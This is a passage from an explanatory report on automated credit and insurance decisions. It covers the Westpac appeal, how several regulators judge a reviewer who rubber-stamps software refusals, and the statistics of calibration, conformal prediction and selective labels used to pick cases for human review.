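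All three appeal judges rejected ASIC's case on interest-only loans. They thought Westpac's method was a legitimate way to estimate repayments that change over the life of a loan.

Westpac conceded that an officer should have seen the 10,877 loans, but only for the purposes of a settlement that never took effect. The courts then held that the Act did not require the calculations that would have sent those loans to an officer. Under section 128, Westpac was entitled to automate all 261,987 loans, though no court decided whether any of them was unsuitable.

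### The dissent

Justice Middleton, dissenting in the Federal Court of Australia, would have found that Westpac broke the law on living expenses. He reasoned that an assessment is a prediction about one person, and that a lender cannot predict whether that person will cut back without looking at what they spend and whether they could give it up. Some people will not give up luxuries such as Wagyu beef. A bank might use a statistical benchmark to judge whether the risk of default is acceptable to the bank, but he treated suitability for the borrower as a different question.

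Justice Middleton and the majority also disagreed about what a referral rule does. Justice Gleeson, in the majority, thought that passing the 70% test was some evidence that a borrower could cope, so the test was part of the assessment even for people it did not refer. Justice Middleton thought it was "just a trigger" that moved some applicants into a different process. On his view, an applicant who stayed below 70% had avoided review by an officer, but nobody had yet assessed their living expenses against the loan. The majority's view prevailed, but his is a useful warning that a rule for deciding who gets human review may be a poor test of whether everyone else is safe.

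He called the absence of manual assessment "significant", but he did not say that a person had to do the assessing, and he accepted that lenders had a great deal of flexibility. For instance, they could compare the declared expenses with the benchmark and use whichever was higher, which simple software can do.

### When the software is simply wrong

Westpac's system worked as the bank designed it, but a programming error raises a different problem. Suppose a fault makes a lender's system record everyone's rent as zero. An applicant who will keep paying $1,800 a month in rent then shows a monthly surplus of $200, when the true result is a shortfall of $1,600. The lender did not choose this method, so it cannot defend the result as reasonable.

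Even so, the error would not automatically breach section 128. ASIC conceded at the Westpac trial that a wrong assessment does not in itself breach that section. The lender would risk liability under sections 131 and 133 for each loan that was in fact unsuitable, and ASIC might argue that a calculation that left out rent was not an assessment of ability to repay. Referring more applications to officers would help only if the officers saw the original form. If their screens took the rent from the same faulty field, they would also see zero.

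### Does it matter who makes the assessment?

There is a strong case that the law governs the quality of an assessment, not who makes it. The duties fall on the licensee, and section 129 requires only that the assessment specify the period it covers and assess whether the loan will be unsuitable. Even ASIC accepted that the lender could choose the "process, rules, formula or approach", as long as it was based on the consumer's financial situation. A credit officer who skims a file can also make a worse assessment than a well-designed program.

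The main difficulty with this argument is that some facts come out only when somebody asks. In another example from Regulatory Guide 209, a lender sees that Chris and Betty both have incomes and assumes that they split the household bills evenly. It approves Chris's loan, which goes into default immediately. Betty's own debts took up most of her income, which the lender would have discovered by contacting her. ASIC presents this as a failure of inquiry, which better arithmetic would not have fixed.

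Westpac's form had a similar weakness. It had no separate lines for medical costs or the support of elderly relatives, so a borrower would have had to include them under groceries or holidays. Two borrowers might each declare $4,000 of living expenses against a benchmark of $2,900, with one spending the extra $1,100 on restaurants and the other on care for a parent. Westpac's formula would have given both the same surplus. An officer who rang them would have learned the difference within minutes.

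But a better form would also have revealed it, for example by asking which expenses the borrower could reduce and requesting evidence for the rest. So the objection shows that a lender must be able to follow up on unusual cases, but it shows that the lender needs a person only where its software cannot do this. In practice the lender will often need one, because a form can ask only the questions that someone thought to include.

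The courts have not settled how far the duty to make reasonable inquiries under section 130 goes. ASIC did not allege that Westpac had breached it, and the Federal Court of Australia expressly left the question open in 2019. A future court could hold that a lender must ask more whenever declared expenses exceed the benchmark. Under that rule, Westpac would have had to ask follow-up questions of 50,050 borrowers, nearly ten times the 5,041 in the settlement.

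The ban on unsuitable loans has a second weakness as a way to keep automated lenders careful. Someone has to prove that particular loans were unsuitable, and as Justice Middleton pointed out, part of the damage has already occurred by then. ASIC had 261,987 loans to choose from but took no allegation that a loan was unsuitable to trial.

### Since the appeal

ASIC decided not to seek leave to appeal to the High Court and said it would review its guidance instead, according to Money Management's *ASIC runs up white flag on Westpac responsible lending* (2020). The guide's document history lists only one change since then, in March 2025, when ASIC added two paragraphs on student loans and made minor consequential edits. The rest of the guide dates from December 2019, six months before the appeal judgment.

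The guide therefore recommends that lenders pay more attention to the individual borrower than the majority required. Departing from it is not a breach. But a lender that ignores a warning sign because its formula produced a surplus would still have to defend its inquiries as reasonable, and it would be liable under section 133 if the loan was unsuitable when it was made.

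## How other regulators define human involvement

Suppose a lender's software recommends declining 1,000 loan applications. A credit officer spends about 20 seconds on each, confirms 980 and overturns 20. Under ASIC's Report 798, this would count as a final check by a person, though not necessarily a meaningful one, but other regulators define human involvement differently.

Regulators also have different reasons for asking about human involvement. European and British privacy law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and a lender avoids those restrictions if a person genuinely reviews the decision. APRA, the prudential regulator, expects banks to involve people in high-risk decisions, and a token reviewer doesn't meet that expectation. Australia's new privacy rule requires a lender to describe its automation whether or not a person takes part.

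The foreign rules do not govern an Australian lender's dealings with customers in Australia. But some of them cover how to tell a genuine review from a token one, which Australian regulators have mostly not addressed.

### APRA's letter on AI

In April 2026 APRA wrote to all the firms it supervises, after examining how some of the largest banks, insurers and superannuation trustees were using AI in late 2025 (APRA 2026). Many were trialling or introducing it in loan processing, claims triage and fraud detection. APRA set out the minimum governance it expects, including an inventory of AI uses, clear ownership of each system throughout its life, and "human involvement for high-risk decisions and accountability".

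The letter does not define "high-risk" or "involvement". Refusing a hardship request looks like an obvious example of a high-risk decision, but a bank might reasonably think first of risks to itself, because APRA's main concern is the soundness of financial institutions. The bank could class a $200 million corporate loan as high-risk and a $5,000 personal loan as low-risk, even though a refusal may hurt the personal applicant more. However, APRA also says that potential customer impacts should help shape a firm's monitoring, which counts against such a narrow reading.

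APRA's letter does not settle whether an officer who spends 20 seconds on each refusal is enough human involvement. The bank could say that a person is involved, and APRA could reply that this is not the involvement it meant. The letter is not a prudential standard, but APRA wrote that it would take stronger supervisory action, and pursue enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

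APRA was more specific about what should happen when the software fails. It expects a credible fallback where AI supports a critical operation. For example, an insurer's staff might confirm the software's recommendations on claims in 20 seconds each, or 180 an hour. If a claim takes 20 minutes to assess without the software, each employee can handle only three an hour. The insurer would then need 60 times the staff hours to process the same claims, so the people who nominally review every claim could not take over from the software for even a day.

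APRA also criticised how firms check their models. Many relied on checks made on a particular date (point-in-time assurance) and checks of selected cases (sample-based assurance). APRA considered both ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few firms had continuous monitoring that would quickly detect drift, bias or a failed control.

Suppose an insurer's auditors examine 200 refused claims in January and find nothing wrong. In February, a software update causes the model to misread one kind of repair invoice, making one in every 100 refusals wrong. Nobody checks again until July. Even then, a new random sample of 200 refusals has about a 13% chance of containing none of the wrong ones (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and if it does contain any, the auditors still have to recognise them.

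Sampling is still useful if firms do it continuously. If about 1% of refusals were wrong, an insurer that rechecked 20 random refusals every working day would find its first wrong one after about five days on average. APRA's complaint seems to be about firms that treat an occasional sample as proof that a changing model still works. It asked for continuous monitoring, in proportion to how critical the use is.

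The letter suggests that a firm's own auditors might miss a token review. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to examine AI, particularly where it involved automated decisions or autonomous agents. It also found boards relying too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries.

### The executive who answers for the system

The Financial Accountability Regime, which APRA and ASIC administer together, makes senior executives of banks, insurers and superannuation trustees personally accountable for their part of the business. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and superannuation trustees since March 2025. It generally does not cover lenders that APRA does not supervise.

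An accountable executive must take "reasonable steps" to prevent matters that would damage the firm's prudential standing or cause it to materially breach certain laws, including the consumer credit legislation. These steps include appropriate governance and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. An executive who fails to do this can lose bonus pay and be disqualified.

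The regime has no test for whether a person reviewed a given application. After the Westpac judgments, a bank does not breach responsible lending law merely because no officer assessed a loan, so a token review is not in itself a breach the executive had to prevent. The executive faces more legal risk if the bank relies on that review to prevent another breach.

Suppose software handles hardship requests and an officer confirms each refusal in 20 seconds. A fault then causes the refusal letters to omit the reasons that credit law requires. An officer who never sees the letters cannot notice the fault, so the head of lending would have to explain what other control was supposed to catch it. Saying that a person approves every refusal would be a poor answer, because the head of lending's own reports showed that each approval took only 20 seconds.

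### A duty to describe, without a right to review

The Privacy Act rule that starts on 10 December 2026 gives customers no right to human review. The rule, in clauses 1.7 to 1.9 of Australian Privacy Principle 1, covers only what an organisation must put in its privacy policy. The OAIC confirmed in its May 2026 issues paper that the rule gives people no right to contest a decision or request information about it, and does not require organisations to notify them. HopgoodGanim Lawyers also advises clients that the rule creates no general right to human review.

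A declined applicant may therefore learn from a bank's privacy policy that the bank uses software to assess loans. This rule does not require the bank to tell the applicant that the software recommended the refusal and an officer spent 20 seconds on it.

Disclosure depends partly on whether a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. Under the government's explanatory memorandum to the bill, something is substantial if it is a key factor in the human's decision. One example is a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, which affects the order in which staff answer them. A spreadsheet that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth would not count as substantial. The recommendation that an officer accepts 98% of the time is surely closer to the hotline score, so the lender has to disclose it.

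It is less clear whether the lender should list these refusals as decisions "made solely" by a program, because the clauses do not define "solely". The OAIC's factors, such as reliance on the output, concern whether a program substantially influences a human decision, and an officer can rely heavily on a recommendation and still contribute something to the decision.

A WA Government paper takes a more practical view of human involvement, listing the decision maker's authority and skills, how explainable the output is, and the resources available, expressly including time to make the decision. Under that approach, the 20 seconds would be relevant evidence, though the paper sets no minimum time.

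Western Australia's privacy statute, which covers public bodies there but not banks generally, also avoids much of the argument about token reviews. It treats a decision as automated if a system "materially assisted" it, meaning that the decision maker relied on a preliminary step by the system and that step had a material bearing on the outcome. Adding an officer who presses "accept" would not take a decision outside that definition, so a public body could not cite the officer's involvement to refuse an affected person's request for human intervention.

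The federal rule may also cover the software that chooses which cases people see. The OAIC's examples of an organisation arranging for a program to make a decision include a case management system that automatically escalates certain complaints. If a bank's software decides which hardship requests reach a specialist, the bank may have to describe that step in its policy, provided the step could significantly affect the customer. The rule also treats a failure to make a decision as a decision. But the bank can leave out commercially confidential information, so it doesn't have to reveal the thresholds.

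### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour.

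A European lender can still let software refuse a loan, but only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or made with the applicant's explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the software uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

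The lender can therefore either have a person genuinely take part before the refusal or, if an exception applies, automate the refusal and make a person available afterwards. A lender that supplies only a token reviewer may do neither, because it will probably not have set up a proper way for applicants to contest decisions it believes a human made.

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under these guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count as human involvement. If staff routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

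The officer in the example would find that test hard to meet, because nobody can read payslips, three months of bank statements and a credit report in 20 seconds. The lender would point to the 20 refusals that the officer overturned, which show that the officer had the power to change the result and used it. The value of this evidence depends on the reasons for overturning them. If all 20 had a mismatched surname highlighted in red on the screen, the officer was applying one more simple rule, and nobody had considered the finances of the other 980 applicants.

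The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban, which applies even if nobody complains. If they are right and no exception covers the refusals, the lender breaks the law each time the officer signs off on a refusal without a real review. If the article only gives people a right they can invoke, the lender has a legal problem only with applicants who invoke it. Rijo reports that the European Commission has since tried to move away from the stricter reading.

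In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority began investigating after 171 French drivers complained, and examined Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that the fine was based on Article 22 and on the duty to inform people about automated decisions.

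The fine shows that a regulator will heavily punish inadequate review, but it does not establish how many minutes of review are adequate. An earlier case is closer to the lender's position. In 2023 Uber argued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its employees had taken part in decisions to deactivate drivers, but the court was not persuaded that their role had been much more than symbolic.

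### When a credit score is already a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from a credit bureau. SCHUFA, a large German bureau, gave a poor score to someone who then failed to get a loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

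In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in case C-634/21, that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. The bureau would then not owe the applicant an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank might not know enough about the score to give one.

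The judgment set no percentage for drawing strongly on a score, but an example shows how the standard might apply. If a lender refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores from the same bureau, the score has practically determined the outcome, even if an officer signed every refusal. If the lender refuses 600, other information is evidently having a substantial effect on its decisions.

This is different from the officer's 98%, which measures agreement with the lender's own software. That software might use the bureau's score as one of 40 inputs, so the officer could rubber-stamp its decisions while the bureau's score had only a modest effect on the result. In that case the lender would have an Article 22 problem, and the bureau might not.

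The same court ruled on trade secrets in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Rijo explains that a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person. If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the claim to the relevant authority or court rather than refuse to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. The licensee that told ASIC its vendors were reluctant to explain their models would have faced stricter disclosure rules in Europe.

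### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the GDPR and regulates how firms build and use AI systems. It classes most systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the firm that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it in a particular case and stop it. The system should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 separately requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

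These duties were originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until 2 December 2027.

Because the Act divides responsibility in this way, a lender can manage an officer badly even when the system is well designed. Suppose the screen shows the applicant's income and debts, the main reasons for the recommendation and a working override button. The provider has a good argument that it satisfied Article 14. If the lender sets a target of 180 applications an hour, the lender has caused the shortage of time, and the question is whether the officer has the support that Article 26 requires. If the screen shows only the word "decline" and an "accept" button, the design is at fault, and giving the officer more time would not fix it.

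Article 14 does not set a minimum time or a maximum rate of agreement, and it does not require a person to consider every credit application, so it does not settle the officer's case. A lender could comply with it by overseeing the system as a whole and still need to address Article 22 separately.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put into law a distinction that European authorities had drawn in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, such as using software to predict whether someone will repay.

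The consequences of failing the test are milder than in the EU. A British lender may generally use software alone to make significant decisions, as long as it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

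A British lender therefore has less reason to keep a token reviewer. If it admits that the software decides, it can move the officer from confirming 1,000 refusals to properly reconsidering those that applicants contest. At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 confirmations take about five and a half hours, which is enough time for 11 half-hour reviews. But applicants who never object would get no review.

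The words "in the taking of the decision" also suggest that timing matters. Someone who rechecks a file after the refusal is sent may provide the human intervention that the Act requires, but they did not take part in the original decision.

The ICO's draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is dated 31 March. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the draft's approach to human involvement covers when the reviewer steps in, whether they can change the outcome, their training and their access to relevant data. The guidance was still unfinished in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its AI and automated-decision guidance as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice. Its draft impact assessment for the guidance (2026) noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement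 inconsistently.

A 2019 ICO post addresses a case very close to the officer's. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system and confidence that nobody would penalise them for it. It also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Decisions made by these reviewers might count as solely automated.

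The post predates the 2025 Act but is still a sensible guide to applying the Act's wording. The officer's 98% agreement rate would not by itself prove that the review was inadequate. The lender could defend it with notes showing what the officer considered in each case, but an officer who spends 20 seconds on a file is unlikely to have written any.

### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, published proposed guidelines on AI risk management for consultation in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, which would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issues the final version. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when assessing a firm's risk.

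Under the proposal, a firm would rate each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stronger controls, including human oversight. The proposal has no numerical test for whether a reviewer's involvement is real.

If a lender's officer confirms 98% of the software's refusals in 20 seconds each, the lender depends on the software for nearly all of the judgement. It should rate its reliance on the software as high, even though every refusal needs a person's approval. That rating would call for better oversight than the lender has. The guidelines would leave much of this reasoning to the lender.

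MAS also published principles in 2018 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analytics. Under these voluntary principles, customers should have channels to ask about, appeal and request a review of decisions that affect them.

### The 20-second officer under each rule

None of these regimes clearly accepts the officer's work as sufficient. The GDPR and the UK Act come closest to rejecting it, because both call for a real contribution to the decision. The others mostly leave the question to the firm and its supervisor.

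| Rule | What the rule is concerned with | Is the officer's check human involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| APRA's letter | Whether people are involved in high-risk decisions | Open, because APRA defines neither term |
| Financial Accountability Regime | Whether an executive took reasonable steps | No test for individual cases |
| Australian Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Whether the privacy policy describes the program's part | Open, but the lender must disclose either way |
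| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision was solely automated | Probably not, unless the officer had real influence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can effectively oversee the system | Open, with no minimum time |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Probably not, unless the lender can show genuine assessment |
| MAS's proposed guidelines | Whether controls match the risk of the AI use | Open, though the figures suggest heavy reliance |

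Both figures in the example are weaker evidence than they look. If the software's recommendations were right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would also confirm 98% of them. The 20-second figure is more damaging, but it is an average. The officer might have reached it by spending 10 seconds on each of 950 straightforward refusals and three and a half minutes on each of the other 50.

An officer who worked that way was in effect choosing which cases to review. Article 22 and the UK test both apply to individual decisions, so the lender might be able to show human involvement in the 50 cases but not in the other 950. It would need records of the time spent on each file, the documents opened and the reasons for each override, because a weekly average would not show which applicants had received a review.

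The lender could also give the 1,000 files to a second officer, with enough time to read them and without the software's recommendations. If the second officer would have approved 60 applicants, the first officer, who overturned only 20 refusals, confirmed at least 40 that a careful colleague would have reversed. Competent officers may disagree about some of those 40, but the lender would still learn far more about the quality of its review than from a 98% confirmation rate.

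## What a confidence score tells you

A lender that can't pay a second officer to reread every file needs another way to find the decisions that are probably wrong. Most systems attach a number to each output. That number may be a risk score, which is about the customer, or a confidence score, which is about the system's own output. A lender that uses risk scores to choose cases for human review can end up with quite different cases than if it used confidence scores.

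### The same 2% from 10,000 borrowers and from 50

Suppose two applicants each get an estimated 2% chance of default. The lender has records of 10,000 borrowers similar to the first, a salaried nurse, and 200 of them defaulted. It has records of only 50 borrowers similar to the second, a seasonal fruit picker, and one of them defaulted. A standard 95% interval for the true default rate runs from about 1.7% to 2.3% for the nurse's group, and from under 0.1% to nearly 11% for the fruit picker's. With thresholds of 3% and 10%, as before, the nurse clearly belongs in the approval band, but the fruit picker could belong in any of the three. The system approves both applicants because it compares only the 2% estimate with its thresholds.

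*Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) suggests reporting an interval instead of a single estimate. A lender could then have a person review any applicant whose interval crosses a threshold.

A risk score implies a confidence. If the system turns a 2% risk into the output "will repay", that output should be correct 98% of the time, but only if the 2% is accurate. The lender has much better grounds for believing that the figure is accurate for nurses.

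Fraud systems usually choose payments for human review by their risk of fraud. Suppose a bank refers payments that score above 80%. Analysts will see a payment with a 97% chance of fraud, which is fairly certain, but not one with a 50% chance, which is the most uncertain. This is reasonable because analysts are there to stop fraud, but it misses fraud that the model scores too low, such as a new kind of scam that scores 1%.

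### Bad luck and missing knowledge

Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces both. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. A borrower with a secure job may have a car accident next year, and no one could predict that from the application. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as with the fruit picker, and more data can usually reduce it.

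With real loans, it is hard to tell how much of a model's error is bad luck. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial text tasks whose true probabilities are known. One is a credit review memo about a company with a 12.3% chance of defaulting within a year, given what the memo reveals. A model that outputs 12.3% has done as well as possible. A lender that treats every such company as safe will still be wrong about roughly one in eight, and so will a credit officer who reads the same memo.

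Sending that memo to an officer therefore helps only if the officer can learn something it leaves out, perhaps by calling the company's main customer. New information can make what looked like chance predictable. But building it into a model has a drawback, as *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A lender that adds industry and region to its scorecard may separate borrowers who used to look alike, but it then has fewer past borrowers in each combination to learn from.

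A confidence score does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. A score of 60% might mean that the borrower belongs to a familiar type that often defaults, or to a type that barely appears in the model's training data. An unfamiliar case can also score 99% if it resembles easy cases in the few respects that the model uses.

### When 95% means 88%

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of outputs that turn out correct:

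*P(output is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every value of p*

Suppose an insurer's software reads repair invoices and gives 1,000 of its outputs a confidence of 0.95. Staff check them all and find that 880 are correct. The error rate is 12%, not the 5% that the score implied, so if the insurer planned for 50 errors, it gets 120.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such gaps. The analyst sorts outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

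*ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|*

If the software gives another 1,000 outputs a confidence of 0.70 and 720 are correct, the gap for that group is 0.02. Averaging it with the 0.07 gap for the outputs at 0.95 gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045. If the insurer skips review only for the outputs at 0.95, the ECE understates the miscalibration in the outputs that no one reviews.

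ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Partly for that reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. But the Brier score mixes poor calibration with the difficulty of the task. The insurer's first 1,000 outputs score about 0.111, and restating their confidence as 0.88 would lower that only to about 0.106. *ProbabilityBench* makes a similar criticism of log loss, also a common measure.

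To choose which cases to review, the insurer needs software that gives correct outputs higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. Software that attached 0.88 to every output and was right 88% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but the insurer could not use its scores to pick out the wrong outputs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

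A system can also rank cases well but be badly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested risk scores from language models on 31 datasets and found that the scores were often consistently too high or too low, but that predictions closer to 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate. A lender could use scores like these to decide which files an officer reads first, but should not treat them as error rates.

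### Correcting the numbers

A firm can repair calibration without rebuilding the model. It compares the model's confidence scores with its accuracy on held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that the model did not train on. It then fits a correction to the scores, usually by temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs, called logits, by a single number T. The firm chooses the T that makes the correct answers in the held-out data most probable. Dividing by T doesn't change the ranking of the possible answers, so it doesn't change the model's accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared calibration methods and found temperature scaling the simplest, the fastest and "surprisingly" often the most effective.

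For a yes-or-no output, the logit is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A T of about 1.48 turns the insurer's 0.95 into 0.88, as it should. But it also turns 0.70 into 0.64, further from the true figure of 0.72. Platt scaling has a second adjustable number:

*new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b*

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.52, the formula gives 0.88 and 0.72, the correct values for both bins. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases as confidence rises. It can fit almost any pattern in which higher confidence means higher accuracy, but each step needs enough held-out cases to be reliable.

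All these corrections can hide differences within a bin. Suppose the 1,000 outputs at 0.95 came from 500 typed invoices and 500 handwritten ones, and the software read 485 of the typed invoices and 395 of the handwritten ones correctly. Recalibration gives every output a confidence of 0.88, which is too low for the typed invoices (97% correct) and too high for the handwritten ones (79% correct).

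The correction also stops working when the mix of cases changes. If a flood brings in many claims from small tradespeople, and handwritten invoices rise to 80% of the total, accuracy falls to about 83% while the stated confidence stays at 0.88. This happens even though the software reads each kind of invoice as well as before. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier research in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the data shifted.

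The insurer will notice only if it keeps checking outputs against the correct answers, including outputs it would otherwise accept. A random check of 200 outputs estimates accuracy to within about five percentage points. That is enough to detect a system that reports 95% confidence but is right 88% of the time, but it could easily miss a fall in accuracy from 88% to 83%.

### Conformal prediction

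Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose an insurer wants software to identify the cause of each property claim. The insurer takes 999 past claims whose causes assessors have established, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. It then sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 900th, which is 0.85.

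For a new claim, the insurer makes a set of every cause that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives storm 90%, the set contains only storm. If it gives storm 50% and burst pipe 40%, the set contains both, and the insurer could send the claim to an assessor.

The guarantee is:

*P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α*

Here α is 0.1. If the new claim is the same sort of claim as the other 999, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. A poor model produces large sets, but they still contain the true cause often enough.

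The argument requires the claims to be exchangeable, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. Claims from before and after a flood are not exchangeable, so drift undermines this guarantee as well.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 1,000 new claims include 900 from houses and 100 from farms, and the sets contain the true cause for 828 of the house claims and 72 of the farm claims. The total of 900 meets the 90% guarantee, but coverage is 92% for houses and 72% for farms. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of this pattern and shows that some stronger guarantees, which would hold for each kind of case, are impossible without further assumptions.

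The insurer can calibrate farm claims separately if it has enough of them. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) did this for groups of survey respondents, with between 32 and 355 people per group in the calibration data. At a 90% guarantee, the threshold for the smallest group is the 30th-lowest of 32 scores, so a couple of unusual cases can shift it substantially. The method in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives exact coverage for any finite list of groups, but someone has to specify the groups, and a type of claim left off the list gets only the guarantee that holds on average across all claims.

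The 90% coverage guarantee applies to all claims together, so an insurer that uses these sets to decide which claims to refer also has to measure the error rate among the claims it doesn't review. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 claims have a single cause in the set, and the insurer processes those without review. The guarantee allows about 100 misses across the 1,000 claims, and all 100 could be among the 600. One in six of the unreviewed claims would then start from the wrong cause, even though overall coverage was still 90%.

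### Applicants who never got the loan

Every method so far requires knowing which outputs were correct, but a lender cannot find out whether the people it declined would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem. One common response is to train and test the model on accepted applicants as if they were the whole population.

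A model trained only on accepted loans can underestimate risk. For example, a lender might decline nearly everyone with a recent missed payment but approve a few who can show that they were in hospital at the time, most of whom repay. A model trained on those loans may give missed payments little weight, because its data doesn't include the hospital records that persuaded the lender's officers. It will then underestimate the risk of default for other applicants with missed payments, and a test on accepted loans will not reveal the error.

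Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. They may give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the declined ones, or use repayment records from an applicant's other loans. The literature review in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found little evidence that the established techniques improve scorecards. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), the worst case, and the most relevant, is when refusals depended on facts missing from the data, as in the hospital example. Reject inference then relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test the result.

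The best evidence comes from *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), which used a lending trial with random assignment to get a test set that represents the true population of borrowers. Reject inference showed only modest potential. Correcting how the lender evaluates its model was more promising. The results suggested about 8% more profit when the lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

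A lender could run its own small trial. If it has declined 5,000 people with an estimated 15% chance of default, it could lend to 200 of them at random and expect 30 defaults. If only 15 defaulted, the model would almost certainly be overstating the risk. But because Australia bans unsuitable loans, an Australian lender would have to choose the 200 from people whose loans it had assessed as suitable but declined for commercial reasons. The trial would not test the other refusals.

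A lender can still check some kinds of confidence score for declined applicants. If software read a salary from a payslip, an officer can compare that figure with the payslip on file. The lender can therefore measure how often the software misreads declined applicants' incomes, even though it can't measure how many of those applicants would have defaulted.

### Three signals from a language model

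A firm that uses a language model to read payslips, invoices and claim forms can get a confidence score in several ways. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one, so the firm can average these probabilities over the answer. It can also prompt the model to output its confidence as a percentage. Or it can run the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree.

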